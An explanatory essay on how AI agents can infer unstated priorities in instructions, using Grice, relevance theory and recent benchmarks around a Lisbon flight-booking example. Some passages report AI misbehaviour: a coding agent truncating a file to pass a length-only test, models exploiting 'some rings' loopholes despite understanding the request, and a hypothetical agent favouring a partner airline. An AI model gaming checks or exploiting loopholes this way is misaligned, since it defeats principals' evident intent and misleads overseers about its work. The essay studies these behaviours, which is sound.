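# Relevance Theory and Unstated Priorities: How an AI System Can Infer What a Task Leaves Unsaid

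## What an instruction leaves out

People who give an AI system a task describe part of what they want and expect the system to work out the rest. They do the same with colleagues, waiters and travel agents, and it usually works because the listener knows a good deal about what people want and why they talk as they do. Linguists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have proposed accounts of how listeners do this or how machines could. The question has become practical with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps, searching, buying, sending and deleting, often with nobody watching.

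Suppose someone tells an AI agent, "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon for Tuesday's meeting." The person giving the instruction is the principal, on whose behalf the agent acts. Taken literally, the request is for the lowest fare to Lisbon on or around Tuesday. That could include a flight that lands after the meeting, a trip with three changes and a night in an airport, a middle seat, or a fare from an obscure reseller whose website requires a scan of the principal's passport. The principal would object to all of these, though to some more strongly than others. Arriving before the meeting, a tolerable number of changes, an aisle seat and care with passport details are *unstated priorities*, things the principal cares about in the task but does not mention in the instruction.

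### Three kinds of unstated priority

These priorities are unstated for different reasons. The principal left out the arrival time because the words "for Tuesday's meeting" already imply it. An agent can search for fares without knowing the purpose of a trip, so the principal most likely mentioned the meeting to let the agent work out when they have to be there. This is an *intended* priority, one the principal means the hearer to infer. The benchmark *UserBench* (2025) consists largely of such cases. Its simulated travellers hold about a hundred different preferences, and each preference comes with a remark that implies it. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule and a dislike of long transit times.

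Care with passport details, by contrast, is a *background* priority, one the principal takes for granted without meaning to communicate it. The principal probably never thought of passports. The standard example comes from the philosopher John Searle, and *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) examines it at length. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes it for granted that the waiter will not deliver the meal to the customer's house, stuff it into the customer's pockets or serve it inside a block of concrete. No order mentions these things, yet a waiter who did any of them would not have carried out the order. Recanati draws two points from Searle that matter for instructions to machines. Every utterance rests on an indefinite number of such assumptions, and a speaker cannot get rid of them by saying more, because the added words rest on background assumptions of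 their own. Even a careful principal who writes a longer request therefore cannot state them all.

What people treat as background depends on the lives they lead. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 requests for help written as if by people under some severe constraint. For example, a refugee without papers might ask how to treat a burn without explaining why they can't go to a hospital. People from the regions concerned recognised the hidden situation in 94.5% of the 200 requests they checked, so the constraint could usually be inferred. All 15 language models tested were better at recognising the situation than at giving advice the person could act on, and their advice scores were 24% lower on average. Iranmanesh and colleagues use Grice's maxims and relevance theory to explain why the constraint goes unsaid, but their scores measure the quality of advice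 and do not test either theory.

Instructions for everyday chores also leave requirements unstated. Someone who says "Delete old documents to free up space" doesn't want to lose active projects or files with no backup, but wouldn't think to say so. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests agents on 205 simulated phone tasks with requirements like these, all of which an agent could discover by looking around before acting. The best of 16 models met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks, and agents often failed because they had not looked first. These results overstate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter removed any task that every frontier model passed.

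The border between intended and background priorities is not sharp. Recanati holds that when it is plain to both customer and waiter that the meal belongs on the table, this is part of what the customer means, even though the customer never says it. A bearable number of changes could fall on either side. One rough test is to imagine the principal's complaint afterwards. "Obviously that's what I meant" suggests an intended priority, while "it never crossed my mind that I'd have to say so" suggests a background one. Some omissions are the principal's fault. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which audits the work of coding agents, divides a task's requirements into those the prompt states and those that follow from the prompt together with the software's documented behaviour. Where the prompt leaves it unclear whether a behaviour is required at all, *TestJack* records a defect in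 the prompt and does not count it against the agent.

A frequent flyer may have a settled habit of choosing the aisle seat, which makes it one more background priority. But plenty of people have no view about seats until they see a seat map. Their priority is *unformed*, meaning that when they make the request, there is no fact about what they want. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, includes preferences of this sort. For example, a traveller doesn't realise that checked luggage matters to them until the agent finds a fare that includes it. Asking in advance does not help, because the traveller has no answer yet. The five models tested each satisfied all of a simulated user's preferences less than 30% of the time, and preferences that formed during the task were among the hardest to satisfy.

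*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) formalizes this by modeling a user as having a *preference state*, the set of features on which the user has formed a preference so far. The set starts small and grows with what the agent shows or explains. Some features need only a question (price, size), some need examples, and some need a technical explanation first. In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, nobody could state a preference on all ten features when simply asked. Examples then drew out a preference in 85% of the cases where people had asked for them, and explanations in 75%. These figures are generous, since any non-empty answer counted as a preference, however lightly held. With every preference spelled out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right item 94.3% of the time. When it instead had five turns of conversation with a simulated user whose preferences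 were still forming, the two together reached the right item 27.6% of the time. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that if preferences form during the interaction, the system helps to produce the signals it is supposed to satisfy. For example, an agent that always shows aisle seats first may lead its principals to prefer them.

Theories of communication explain how a hearer recovers what a speaker means, so they apply most directly to intended priorities. They apply less well to background priorities, because the principal meant nothing by leaving them out and the hearer has to know them from another source. They apply even less well to unformed priorities, because there is nothing yet to recover. An agent that perfectly understood what speakers mean could therefore still book a middle seat that the principal didn't want.

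### Why omission is dangerous for an optimiser

A travel agent who misses a priority usually does little damage, because ordinary cheap tickets are ordinary in other respects too. A system that searches hard for the best score on only what the principal mentioned can do more. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the principal values it (economists call this a utility function). An optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest number. If it works from an incomplete copy of the principal's reward function, that copy is called a *proxy*.

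In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves a person worse off than before. In their model, the world has L attributes, and the person wants more of each. Each attribute has a minimum value, and limited resources rule out some combinations. The machine receives a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The proxy's formula is fixed, and its value rises with each attribute it covers. The machine optimises until that value reaches its upper limit.

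Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy because these are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts strong on diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. The formulas give the following values along one possible path.

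| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises over the first half of the path, because revenue and engagement were scarce and could be raised with little loss of the other two attributes. Past the midpoint, each further unit of revenue or engagement takes away more than a unit of the other two, and true utility falls until it is lower than at the start. The proxy rises the whole way, so anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

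Two theorems generalise the example. First, if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its floor. Otherwise the machine could lower one of them a little, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. That need not be a disaster if the floor is tolerable. The second, stronger theorem concerns attributes that can fall a long way. It requires that, for any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, optimisation ends at or below that level if an attribute outside the proxy can fall far enough. The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Diminishing returns on each attribute guarantee it, given some technical assumptions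 about how utility and resource use add up.

A flight search does not meet all of these assumptions, because there are only so many tickets on sale and the agent stops after buying one, but the same mechanism applies. Night departures, extra changes and careless resellers are much of the reason the cheapest fares are cheap, so an agent that searches harder on price alone is more likely to choose them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) show more generally that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective defined over outcomes does worse than one that acts at random. They also show that the objective can hold no more information, measured in bits, about what its designer wants than the message that conveyed it, and that a safe objective would take an impractically long message, far longer than the ten-word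 Lisbon request.

Evidence from working agents fits the pattern, though none of these agents optimises without limit. A suite of software tests is also a proxy, since it checks only some of what a task requires. Yao and colleagues audited 4,487 pieces of work that coding agents had produced and that had passed their benchmarks' tests, and found that 34.4% violated a requirement of the task. Many of the agents had merely overlooked a case. One agent had to produce compressed data, but the test compared only the length, so the agent cut bytes from a valid file until it was short enough and no longer a compressed file.

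In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information from the instructions for 48 office and command-line tasks. They ran five models on each task in four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools. With full instructions, agents completed 77.0% of the runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7%. With the constraints left out, they completed 77.5%, but compliance fell to 4.7%, and no run both finished the task and respected the constraints. Leaving out the goal instead cut completion to 13.8%, which a principal would at least notice, whereas a missing constraint can leave the finished work looking normal. The experiment is better evidence of the effects of omission than of the agents' ability to infer what was omitted, because the scoring held them to restrictions that a careful human might not have guessed either.

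Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The machine can hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Or the person can revise the proxy at regular intervals to include the attributes that matter most at that point, which guarantees improvement as long as the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the person's reactions. Combining the two reaches the best possible state. However, the machine must be able to identify the unmentioned attributes to hold them still, and revising the proxy helps only if the person notices in time what is missing.

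### Machines that do what their users mean

An older proposal is that the machine should fill the gaps itself by doing what the user means. *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes six levels of this ability, using the example of a machine told to cure a patient's cancer.

1. With no understanding of human intentions, the machine may propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, and people have to veto such plans one by one.
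2. At "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike", it has a general idea of what people care about, health included, so its plan already seals off any blood vessels it cuts.
3. At "Do What You Know I Understood", it also models what its users believe, and reports where it expects something different from what they expect.
4. At "Do What I Know I Mean", it has a psychological model of its users and can guess why they want the patient cured.
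5. At "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", it notices when a further piece of knowledge might change a user's mind.
6. At "Extrapolated Volition", it does what the user would have asked for if the user were as intelligent as the machine.

General knowledge of what people dislike comes early on this ladder, before any model of the individual. It is enough for an agent to protect the passport details without reading anything into the principal's words. The aisle seat, for someone who has never thought about seats, falls under "Do What I Don't Know I Mean", where Arbital mostly advises warning the user instead of acting on the guess. Moving up the ladder also adds risks. A machine with an accurate model of human psychology can deceive more easily, and one that guesses right 99% of the time leads its user to stop checking.

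### Bayes' rule and four answers

Arbital's levels name abilities and give no method for building them. Much of the work on methods relies on one piece of arithmetic. Suppose an agent wants to know whether its principal likes the aisle, and 40% of business travellers do. That figure is the *prior*, the probability before looking at any evidence about this particular person. The agent then finds that the principal's last booking was an aisle seat. Say that people who like the aisle book it 90% of the time, and other people end up there 30% of the time. Out of 100 travellers, 36 like the aisle and booked it, and 18 booked it without caring. The probability that this principal likes the aisle is now 36 out of 54, or two thirds. That is the *posterior*, the probability after the evidence. *Bayes' rule* is the general formula:

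P(hypothesis given evidence) = P(evidence given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The hypothesis can be an entire reward function, which covers much more than a preference about seats, and the evidence can be a choice, a habit or a sentence.

There are four main accounts of how an agent should work out what an instruction leaves unsaid. The philosopher Paul Grice held that hearers expect speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, and infer what a speaker must mean to meet those expectations. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory replaces these four expectations with one, that an utterance is worth the effort of interpreting it, and holds that the hearer looks for the context that makes it so. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers the reward function that would best explain a person's behaviour. In instruction following that models the speaker,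 the agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which priorities would have led the principal to choose these words over others.

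## Grice's maxims applied to instructions

Paul Grice observed that conversation is usually a joint effort. The speakers share a purpose, or at least accept a common direction, and at each point some remarks would serve it and others would not. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) turned this into a general rule, the *Cooperative Principle*: make each contribution what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires at that stage. He divided the more specific maxims under this principle into four groups.

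- *Quantity*: Give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- *Quality*: Do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack evidence for.
- *Relation*: Be relevant.
- *Manner*: Be clear. Avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and keep things in order.

Grice used his maxims, which read like advice on speaking well, to explain how hearers understand more than speakers say. When a hearer trusts a speaker to follow the maxims and a remark seems to break one, the hearer works out what the speaker must be thinking for the remark to make sense. That thought is the *implicature*, something the speaker means without saying it. This account appeals to people building AI agents because it needs no list of hidden meanings for each phrase. A few general expectations, plus knowledge of the situation, cover remarks that nobody has made before. Grice also required that a hearer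 who grasps a conversational implicature by intuition still be able to support it with an argument. An agent that reasoned this way could show its principal the steps.

### How a hearer works out an implicature

In one of Grice's examples, a motorist beside a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies "There is a garage round the corner." The motorist gathers that the garage is probably open and has petrol to sell, though the passer-by mentioned neither. Written out, the motorist's reasoning goes like this:

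1. The passer-by said that there is a garage round the corner.
2. I have no reason to think the passer-by isn't cooperating.
3. The remark would be irrelevant to my empty tank unless the passer-by thought the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol.
4. The passer-by knows that I can see this, and has done nothing to stop me from thinking it.
5. So the passer-by means me to think that I can get petrol there.

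The third step is the demanding one, because the extra thought has to be *needed* to make sense of the remark, not just probably true. To work it out, the hearer uses the ordinary meaning of the words, the maxims, the context and background knowledge, and assumes that all of this is available to the speaker too. The passer-by could cancel the implicature by adding "but it closed an hour ago", without contradicting anything already said.

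The passer-by observes the maxims throughout, but speakers can also *flout* a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that nobody could take it for an attempt to mislead. Grice imagines a teacher's reference for a philosophy job that praises only the candidate's English and attendance. The teacher knows the candidate and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the candidate is no good at philosophy. A principal who answers "one with a roof" when the agent asks what sort of hotel to book is also flouting a maxim, and means that any ordinary hotel will do.

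To *violate* a maxim is to break it quietly, which may mislead the hearer. Kasmirli (2016), in *Conversational Implicature*, gives the example of Samuel Bronston, a film producer. A lawyer asked him under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and Bronston replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. The lawyer took this to mean that Bronston had never had one himself, but he had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. His answer was literally true, and the US Supreme Court reversed his perjury conviction. The answer misled the lawyer because he trusted Bronston to give all the information the question called for.

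### From statements to requests

Grice wrote the maxims as if people talked only to exchange information. He called this too narrow and said that the scheme should also cover directing the actions of others. He did not work out this extension, but he offered parallels from practical help. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. Someone baking a cake who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt, or a good book while mixing the ingredients. These are expectations about what a helper does, so they apply to an agent's actions as well as to a principal's words. An agent that is asked to book a flight to Lisbon and also books a hotel does more than was requested, like a helper who hands over six screws when four are needed.

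Most of the maxims apply to the wording of requests with little change. Quality needs some adjustment because a request is neither true nor false. A natural equivalent is that people ask for what they want and have some reason to think it possible. Hearers go beyond the literal words of requests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives the example "Could you close the door?", which is phrased as a question, but people respond by closing the door. Sterken and Kirkpatrick, in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context* (2025), imagine friends deciding where to eat. When one says "My knee is hurting", the others understand this as a request for somewhere close.

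"Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon for Tuesday's meeting" works like the remark about the garage. The agent could look up fares without knowing about the meeting, and has no reason to think that the principal is rambling. The meeting is relevant only if it affects which flight to choose, most obviously because the principal has to be there when it starts. The principal can expect the agent to see this, and has added nothing to rule it out. So the principal means the cheapest flight that arrives in time. Adding "I don't mind missing the start" would cancel this implicature but not the rest of the request.

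Quantity explains why the principal did not simply say so. The agent could work out the arrival time, so stating it would have given more information than the exchange required. Grice points out that surplus information can even mislead, because hearers look for a reason behind it. If the principal had added "and make sure it's a real airline", the agent might wonder whether the principal had heard about a fraud. (Grice was not sure that this needed a maxim of its own, since irrelevance might cover it.)

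There is some evidence that writers omit what readers can infer. *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024), a survey of 78 papers on language technology, describes a method by Sorower and colleagues (2011) for learning general rules from concise texts such as news articles. The method models how likely a writer is to mention a given fact, assuming that writers are truthful and concise, and it inferred more from the texts than standard methods did.

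An agent can't use the same reasoning to infer that it should protect the principal's passport details, which is a background priority. The request makes sense without assuming the principal has thought about passports, so there is no implicature to work out. The agent can use the maxim of quantity to explain why mentioning the details would be odd, but only if it already knows that people want them kept safe.

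### Does an incomplete instruction violate Quantity?

Engineers who apply the maxims to instructions tend to treat incompleteness as a fault. *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), which builds the maxims into agents based on language models, lists ambiguity, incompleteness, invalidity and irrelevance as problems an agent must cope with. One could read this list as matching each fault to one maxim, so that an incomplete instruction violates Quantity.

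Grice's text does not support this pairing. The maxim of Quantity requires as much information as the purpose of the exchange calls for, and a speaker need not supply what the hearer can easily fill in. Grice lists the garage exchange among his examples in which no maxim is violated, or at least not clearly, even though the passer-by didn't say whether the garage was open. The same applies to a principal who leaves out the arrival time. Searle also argued, using a steak order as his example, that nobody can state every assumption behind a request. If every omission violated Quantity, every instruction would violate it, and an agent would learn nothing from identifying a violation.

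An instruction gives too little information when the agent needs something it cannot work out. Suppose the principal has two meetings in Lisbon on Tuesday, one at nine and one at four, and nothing shows which one the trip is for. Then "Tuesday's meeting" is not specific enough, and the principal probably left out the detail by mistake. The benchmark *TestJack* similarly distinguishes defects in a prompt from failures of the agent.

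An agent that treats every gap in an instruction as a fault will keep asking about things that the principal reasonably thought were clear. If it mistakes an ordinary omission for flouting, it will look for a hidden message. How easily an omission can be filled depends on what the listener already knows. A human assistant who has worked for the principal for ten years knows that the principal hates changing planes, but a newly installed agent doesn't, so the same sentence can give the assistant enough information and the agent too little. A principal who overestimates what the agent knows may not realize that anything is missing.

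### Where the maxims do not settle the question

Grice's maxims don't settle whether the principal should have added "no more than one change." The agent may not know about the limit, which is a reason to state it, but the maxims also call for brevity and for no more information than necessary. Grice discusses clashes between maxims, but his example sets Quantity against Quality. Someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." This is less than the traveller needs, and the traveller infers that the speaker doesn't know the town and won't make one up. Grice also remarks that people judge long-windedness more mildly than falsehood, but he doesn't similarly rank completeness against brevity.

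As a result, an agent can draw opposite conclusions from the principal's silence about changes. It could reason that a principal with a limit would have mentioned it, since the agent had no way of guessing it, and so three changes are fine. Or it could reason that the principal thought the limit too obvious to mention, and so three changes are unacceptable. Both arguments follow the maxims but differ over what the principal believed the agent already knew, and the maxims do not provide that information. Krause and Vossen report a related complaint by Chen and van Deemter (2023) that researchers studying how people describe objects often invoke Grice when they discuss saying too much or too little, without making clear what "required" means.

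Sometimes the agent can tell that there is an implicature without knowing exactly what it is. Grice accepts that several thoughts might each make sense of a remark, and says that the speaker has then implicated that one or another of them holds. The list of possibilities may have no definite end. "For Tuesday's meeting" could mean arriving by the time it starts, arriving with an hour to cross the city, or arriving the night before to get some sleep. An agent has to choose one of these to buy a ticket, though a hearer in conversation could leave the meaning vague.

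The Lisbon example depends mostly on the maxim of Relation, which Grice developed least. He admitted that "Be relevant" conceals difficult questions about what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift as people talk. Kasmirli concludes that general principles play at best a limited part in explaining implicature, and that context and the speaker's intentions matter more. Sterken and Kirkpatrick note that relevance theorists do not appeal to conversational norms at all.

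### Maxims proposed for AI

Other researchers have kept the maxims and added to them. Panfili, Duman and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens*, watched 23 regular users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa talk to it in a laboratory. They recorded 2,279 exchanges, looked for replies that might violate a maxim, and had the users rate replies from one to five.

| Maxim | Possible violations by Alexa | Average rating |
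|---|---|---|
| Relation | 471 | 2.86 |
| Quantity | 135 | 4.15 |
| Manner | 109 | 3.56 |
| Quality | 7 | 4.71 |

Irrelevant replies were the most common problem and the one users rated lowest. Users complained of too little information but hardly ever of too much. The researchers decided what counted as a violation, and users gave many of those replies the highest rating, so the counts do not directly measure dissatisfaction. The study applied the maxims to Alexa's replies and did not test how well Alexa inferred what users had left out. One user did accept blame for an unclear request, saying, "I should've been more specific with my question. That's on me."

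Some complaints fitted none of the four maxims. One user had only said "Alexa, set a timer for" when Alexa interrupted with "Timer for how long?" The question was sensible, but the interruption annoyed the user. Others disliked unsolicited suggestions. Panfili and colleagues therefore proposed, as a hypothesis for further testing, a maxim of *Priority*, that humans take conversational priority over AI. This maxim concerns who gets to speak and who may interrupt, not unstated priorities.

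*Language Models in Dialogue* (2024), by Miehling and colleagues, attributes many of language models' failings in conversation to violations of Grice's maxims. It also proposes two new maxims, *benevolence*, which concerns avoiding harm, and *transparency*, which concerns being open about the limits of what the model knows and can do.

Later researchers have taken up these proposals only in part. In summarizing the Alexa study, Krause and Vossen report the frustration with irrelevant replies but omit Priority. They list benevolence and transparency, along with a maxim of Trust that Wölfel and colleagues (2024) added for German-language teaching chatbots. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Gricean Maxims to a Human-LLM Interaction Cycle*, also mention benevolence and transparency, but chose to rework the original four maxims. In four workshops, ten communication experts, designers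 and regular users reviewed real conversations with language models and produced 102 design ideas. From these ideas, Kim and colleagues concluded that the participants had extended Quality to include earning the user's trust, and Relation to include following the user's wider context and changing goals. Rappa, Tang and Cooper (2026), in *Making sense together*, returned to Grice's Cooperative Principle to study how students communicate with language models.

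Most of these additions concern how a machine should behave in a conversation and would not help an agent discover that its principal wants an aisle seat. The broader version of Relation comes closest to helping, but it is a design idea from a small group, and Kim and colleagues did not build a system to test it.

### Understanding a request and honouring it

An agent could work out every implicature correctly and still not do what the principal wants. Davies (2000) discusses an exchange in which one person asks "Is there another pint of milk?" and another replies "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes." The maxims explain how the first person understands that the milk has run out and that more is on its way, but they do not make the other person buy it. Krause and Vossen credit Davies with the phrase "cooperation drift" in connection with the need to distinguish Grice's sense of cooperation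 from the everyday one. Grice allows that two people might cooperate to mend a car while each plans to drive off in it and strand the other.

Children learn early to exploit the difference between the literal words of an instruction and what the speaker wants. Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues, in *Loopholes* (2021), give the example of a girl whose father tells her to put her tablet down, so she puts it down on the table and keeps playing. In their survey of 260 parents, who reported on 425 children, 60% of the children used such loopholes or had used them in the past, typically starting at the age of five or six. In a separate experiment, 55 adults judged that a loophole would get a child into less trouble than outright refusal, and that parents would find it funnier. To exploit a loophole on purpose, a child has to understand what the parent wants, notice that the words also allow something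 else, and prefer that alternative.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether language models do this too. They told each model to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as it could, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of the rings. People who ask for some rings want more than one, but a single ring arguably meets the request. The researchers varied the stock from 10 objects to 10,000, and in other trials varied the price. They also asked the models directly whether the user wanted one object or more than one.

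Of the 14 models, 11 answered that direct question correctly every time. One of the 11, Llama-3.1-70B, still gave only one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). Gemini 2.0 Flash also exploited the loophole. Neither gave more when it had 10,000 objects to give away or when the objects were cheap. Other models that did equally well on the question, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, generally gave more than one.

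Another test used rules that combined "and" and "or" ambiguously. In a card game, for example, a card earned 10 points if it was "diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 points otherwise. The model held a black, heart-shaped card with an H. If the H is enough, the card earns 10 points. If the card must also be a diamond, it earns 90. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and argued for 90. The researchers also swapped the payoffs, so that a model that always read the rule the same way would gain nothing overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most of any model, though it was far from finding the higher-scoring reading every time. A version about tax law is harder to interpret because many models thought the government would prefer people to pay less tax, which left no conflict to exploit.

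The third test used 36 stories from later work by Bridgers and colleagues. In one, somebody asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the worker can fill the printer, refuse, or use a loophole by adding a single sheet. People's use of loopholes depends on whether the request comes from a boss, an equal or a subordinate, but the models showed no consistent difference.

The researchers put the conflicting goal in the models' instructions, so the experiments are poor evidence that a model working only for its principal would look for loopholes. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The first test does show that a model can identify what a user means and then act on a different reading. That could easily happen in commercial use, where an agent often has instructions from a company as well as requests from a customer. If a travel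 site tells its agent to favour a partner airline, a customer who asks for "some options" might get only one fare, from the partner, even though the agent understood the request.

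## Relevance theory: supplying what makes a request worth making

The Lisbon example depends on Grice's maxim of Relation, but Grice never defined relevance. Dan Sperber, a French cognitive scientist, and Deirdre Wilson, a British linguist, tried to define it. In *Relevance* (1995, first published in 1986), they complain that an appeal to the maxim is really an appeal to intuition, and that explanations in Grice's style come after the fact. Anyone who already knows what a speaker meant can argue from the maxims to that meaning, but could often argue just as convincingly for something the speaker never had in mind. The principal's silence about changes of plane, for example, can be used to support opposite conclusions.

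Sperber and Wilson's alternative combines a definition of relevance with a procedure by which the hearer settles on one interpretation.

### Effects and effort

In relevance theory, remarks, sights, sounds and memories are all inputs that can be relevant. Wilson and Sperber, in *Relevance Theory* (2004), call an input relevant to a person when processing it together with what the person already believes produces a positive *cognitive effect*, a worthwhile change to their beliefs. Drawing a false conclusion also changes a person's beliefs, but it doesn't count as a positive effect.

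Suppose a commuter sees a train pull in, looks at a watch, remembers the timetable and concludes that the train is late. This conclusion is a *contextual implication*, because it follows from the new input and the background knowledge together but from neither alone. Wilson and Sperber consider contextual implications the most important type of cognitive effect. The late train can also strengthen the commuter's existing belief that the service is getting worse, or lead the commuter to revise or abandon a belief, such as that there will be time to shop on the way to work.

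Relevance also depends on *processing effort*, the work of perceiving, remembering and inferring. Other things being equal, greater positive effects make an input more relevant, and greater effort makes it less relevant. Van der Henst and Sperber (2004), in *Testing the cognitive and communicative principles of relevance*, illustrate this with a traveller who wants the next train to Bordeaux. "It's at 3:24" is more relevant than "It's after three" because the traveller can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "It's 36 minutes before four", which supports exactly the same conclusions but requires the traveller to subtract first.

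Wilson and Sperber's *Cognitive Principle of Relevance* holds that human cognition tends to maximise relevance. They argue that evolution favoured efficient minds, so people automatically tend to notice inputs that are likely to be relevant, recall useful assumptions, and draw inferences that make the most of both.

### What a hearer may expect

Someone who knows that other minds work this way can take advantage of it. A guest who wants another drink can leave an empty glass where the host will see it, and the host may conclude that the guest *might* like one. If the guest waves the glass at the host instead, the host can conclude that the guest *would* like one. Waving the glass is an *ostensive* act, one that openly shows an intention to convey something. The guest is asking for the host's attention, and people only give their attention to what seems worth it. According to Wilson and Sperber's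 *Communicative Principle of Relevance*, every ostensive act, including every utterance, conveys a presumption of its own *optimal relevance*. The presumption has two clauses.

- (a) The act is relevant enough to repay the effort of processing it.
- (b) Nothing else that the speaker was able and willing to produce would have been more relevant.

Clause (a) sets a fairly high minimum, because the utterance has to be more relevant than anything else the hearer could attend to at that moment. Under clause (b), the hearer can expect more. If someone says "I've already written a third of the paper", the listener can infer that they have not written half, since "half" would have been more relevant and just as easy to say. But the hearer can expect only as much relevance as the speaker is able and willing to provide, since speakers don't know everything, can't always think of the best words, and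 may want to keep a secret or be polite.

### From words to meaning

These expectations justify a simple *comprehension procedure*. The hearer follows a path of least effort, testing interpretations in the order they come to mind, and stops when one satisfies the expectation of relevance (or when it's time to give up). Trying the easiest interpretation first makes sense because a speaker who wants to be understood will try to make the intended meaning easy to find. Stopping at the first satisfactory interpretation makes sense because the speaker should have worded the utterance to spare the hearer the extra effort of choosing between two equally good ones. The result may still be wrong, but Wilson and Sperber regard it as the best guess a rational hearer can make.

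In their main example, Peter asks Mary whether John has paid back the money he owed her, and Mary says, "No. He forgot to go to the bank." Peter now wants to know why John hasn't paid. If he takes "bank" to mean a place that holds money, he quickly thinks of the assumption that forgetting to go there can leave a person unable to repay a debt. Taking it to mean a river bank doesn't help. Peter needs this assumption about repayment to make sense of the reply, so he accepts it as an *implicated premise*. Together with what Mary said, it yields the *implicated conclusion* that John couldn't repay her because he forgot to go to the bank.

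Peter also adjusts the explicit meaning of Mary's words. He takes "the bank" to be one where John has an account, since forgetting to visit the World Bank, for example, would explain nothing, and he takes "go to the bank" to mean going there to withdraw money. He works out the explicit meaning, the implicated premise and the implicated conclusion in parallel, adjusting each until they fit together.

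The conclusion about why John hasn't paid is a *strong implicature*, because without it, or something very close to it, Mary's reply would not be relevant. Peter might also gather that John may repay her the next time he goes to the bank. This is a *weak implicature*. It makes the reply more relevant, but several similar thoughts would have done so equally well, so Peter is partly responsible for settling on this one.

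### What Sperber and Wilson reject in Grice

Sperber and Wilson keep Grice's view that understanding a speaker means inferring what the speaker intends, but they drop his Cooperative Principle and maxims. Addressing someone conveys a presumption of relevance, so relevance is not a rule that speakers can obey or flout. Even a liar conveys this presumption, because a liar needs the listener's attention as much as a friend does.

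Clause (b) lets a hearer infer that someone who says too little is either unable or unwilling to say more. A principal who pointedly ignores an agent's question about the purpose of a trip, for example, may be conveying that the purpose is none of the agent's business. Wilson and Sperber argue that Grice's framework allows a speaker to implicate inability but not unwillingness, because unwillingness would breach the principle on which implicatures depend.

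In *Truthfulness and Relevance*, Wilson and Sperber (2002) also reject the idea that hearers expect literal truth. They argue that expectations of relevance govern literal, loose and figurative speech alike. Suppose Mary tells Peter that a novel "puts me to sleep". On Grice's account, Peter considers the literal meaning, finds it blatantly false and looks for another. On Wilson and Sperber's account, Peter wants an opinion of the book, so he takes Mary to mean that it is extremely boring and stops there, without considering whether she actually fell asleep. Similarly, an agent told to find a flight that lands "at noon" need not reject one that lands at 11:50.

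### The Lisbon request, step by step

Sperber and Wilson developed their theory for people, so applying it to an AI agent extends it. The table applies their procedure to the request "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon for Tuesday's meeting", modeled on their analysis of John and the bank. In this example, the principal's calendar shows one meeting in Lisbon next Tuesday, at two o'clock.

| What the agent assumes | Where the assumption comes from |
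|---|---|
| The principal has asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon "for" a meeting on some Tuesday | The words alone, which leave open which meeting and cheapest among which flights |
| The request is worth processing, and as relevant as the principal was able and willing to make it | The presumption of optimal relevance |
| The mention of the meeting will help in choosing a flight | The same presumption, applied to an agent that has to choose a flight |
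| People who fly to a meeting usually need to be there when it starts | The first assumption to come to mind that would make the meeting matter (an implicated premise) |
| The principal wants the cheapest of the flights that would get them to next Tuesday's two o'clock meeting | The explicit content, filled in from the calendar and narrowed to fit the premise |
| The flight must reach Lisbon in time for two o'clock | The premise and the explicit content together (an implicated conclusion, and a strong implicature) |
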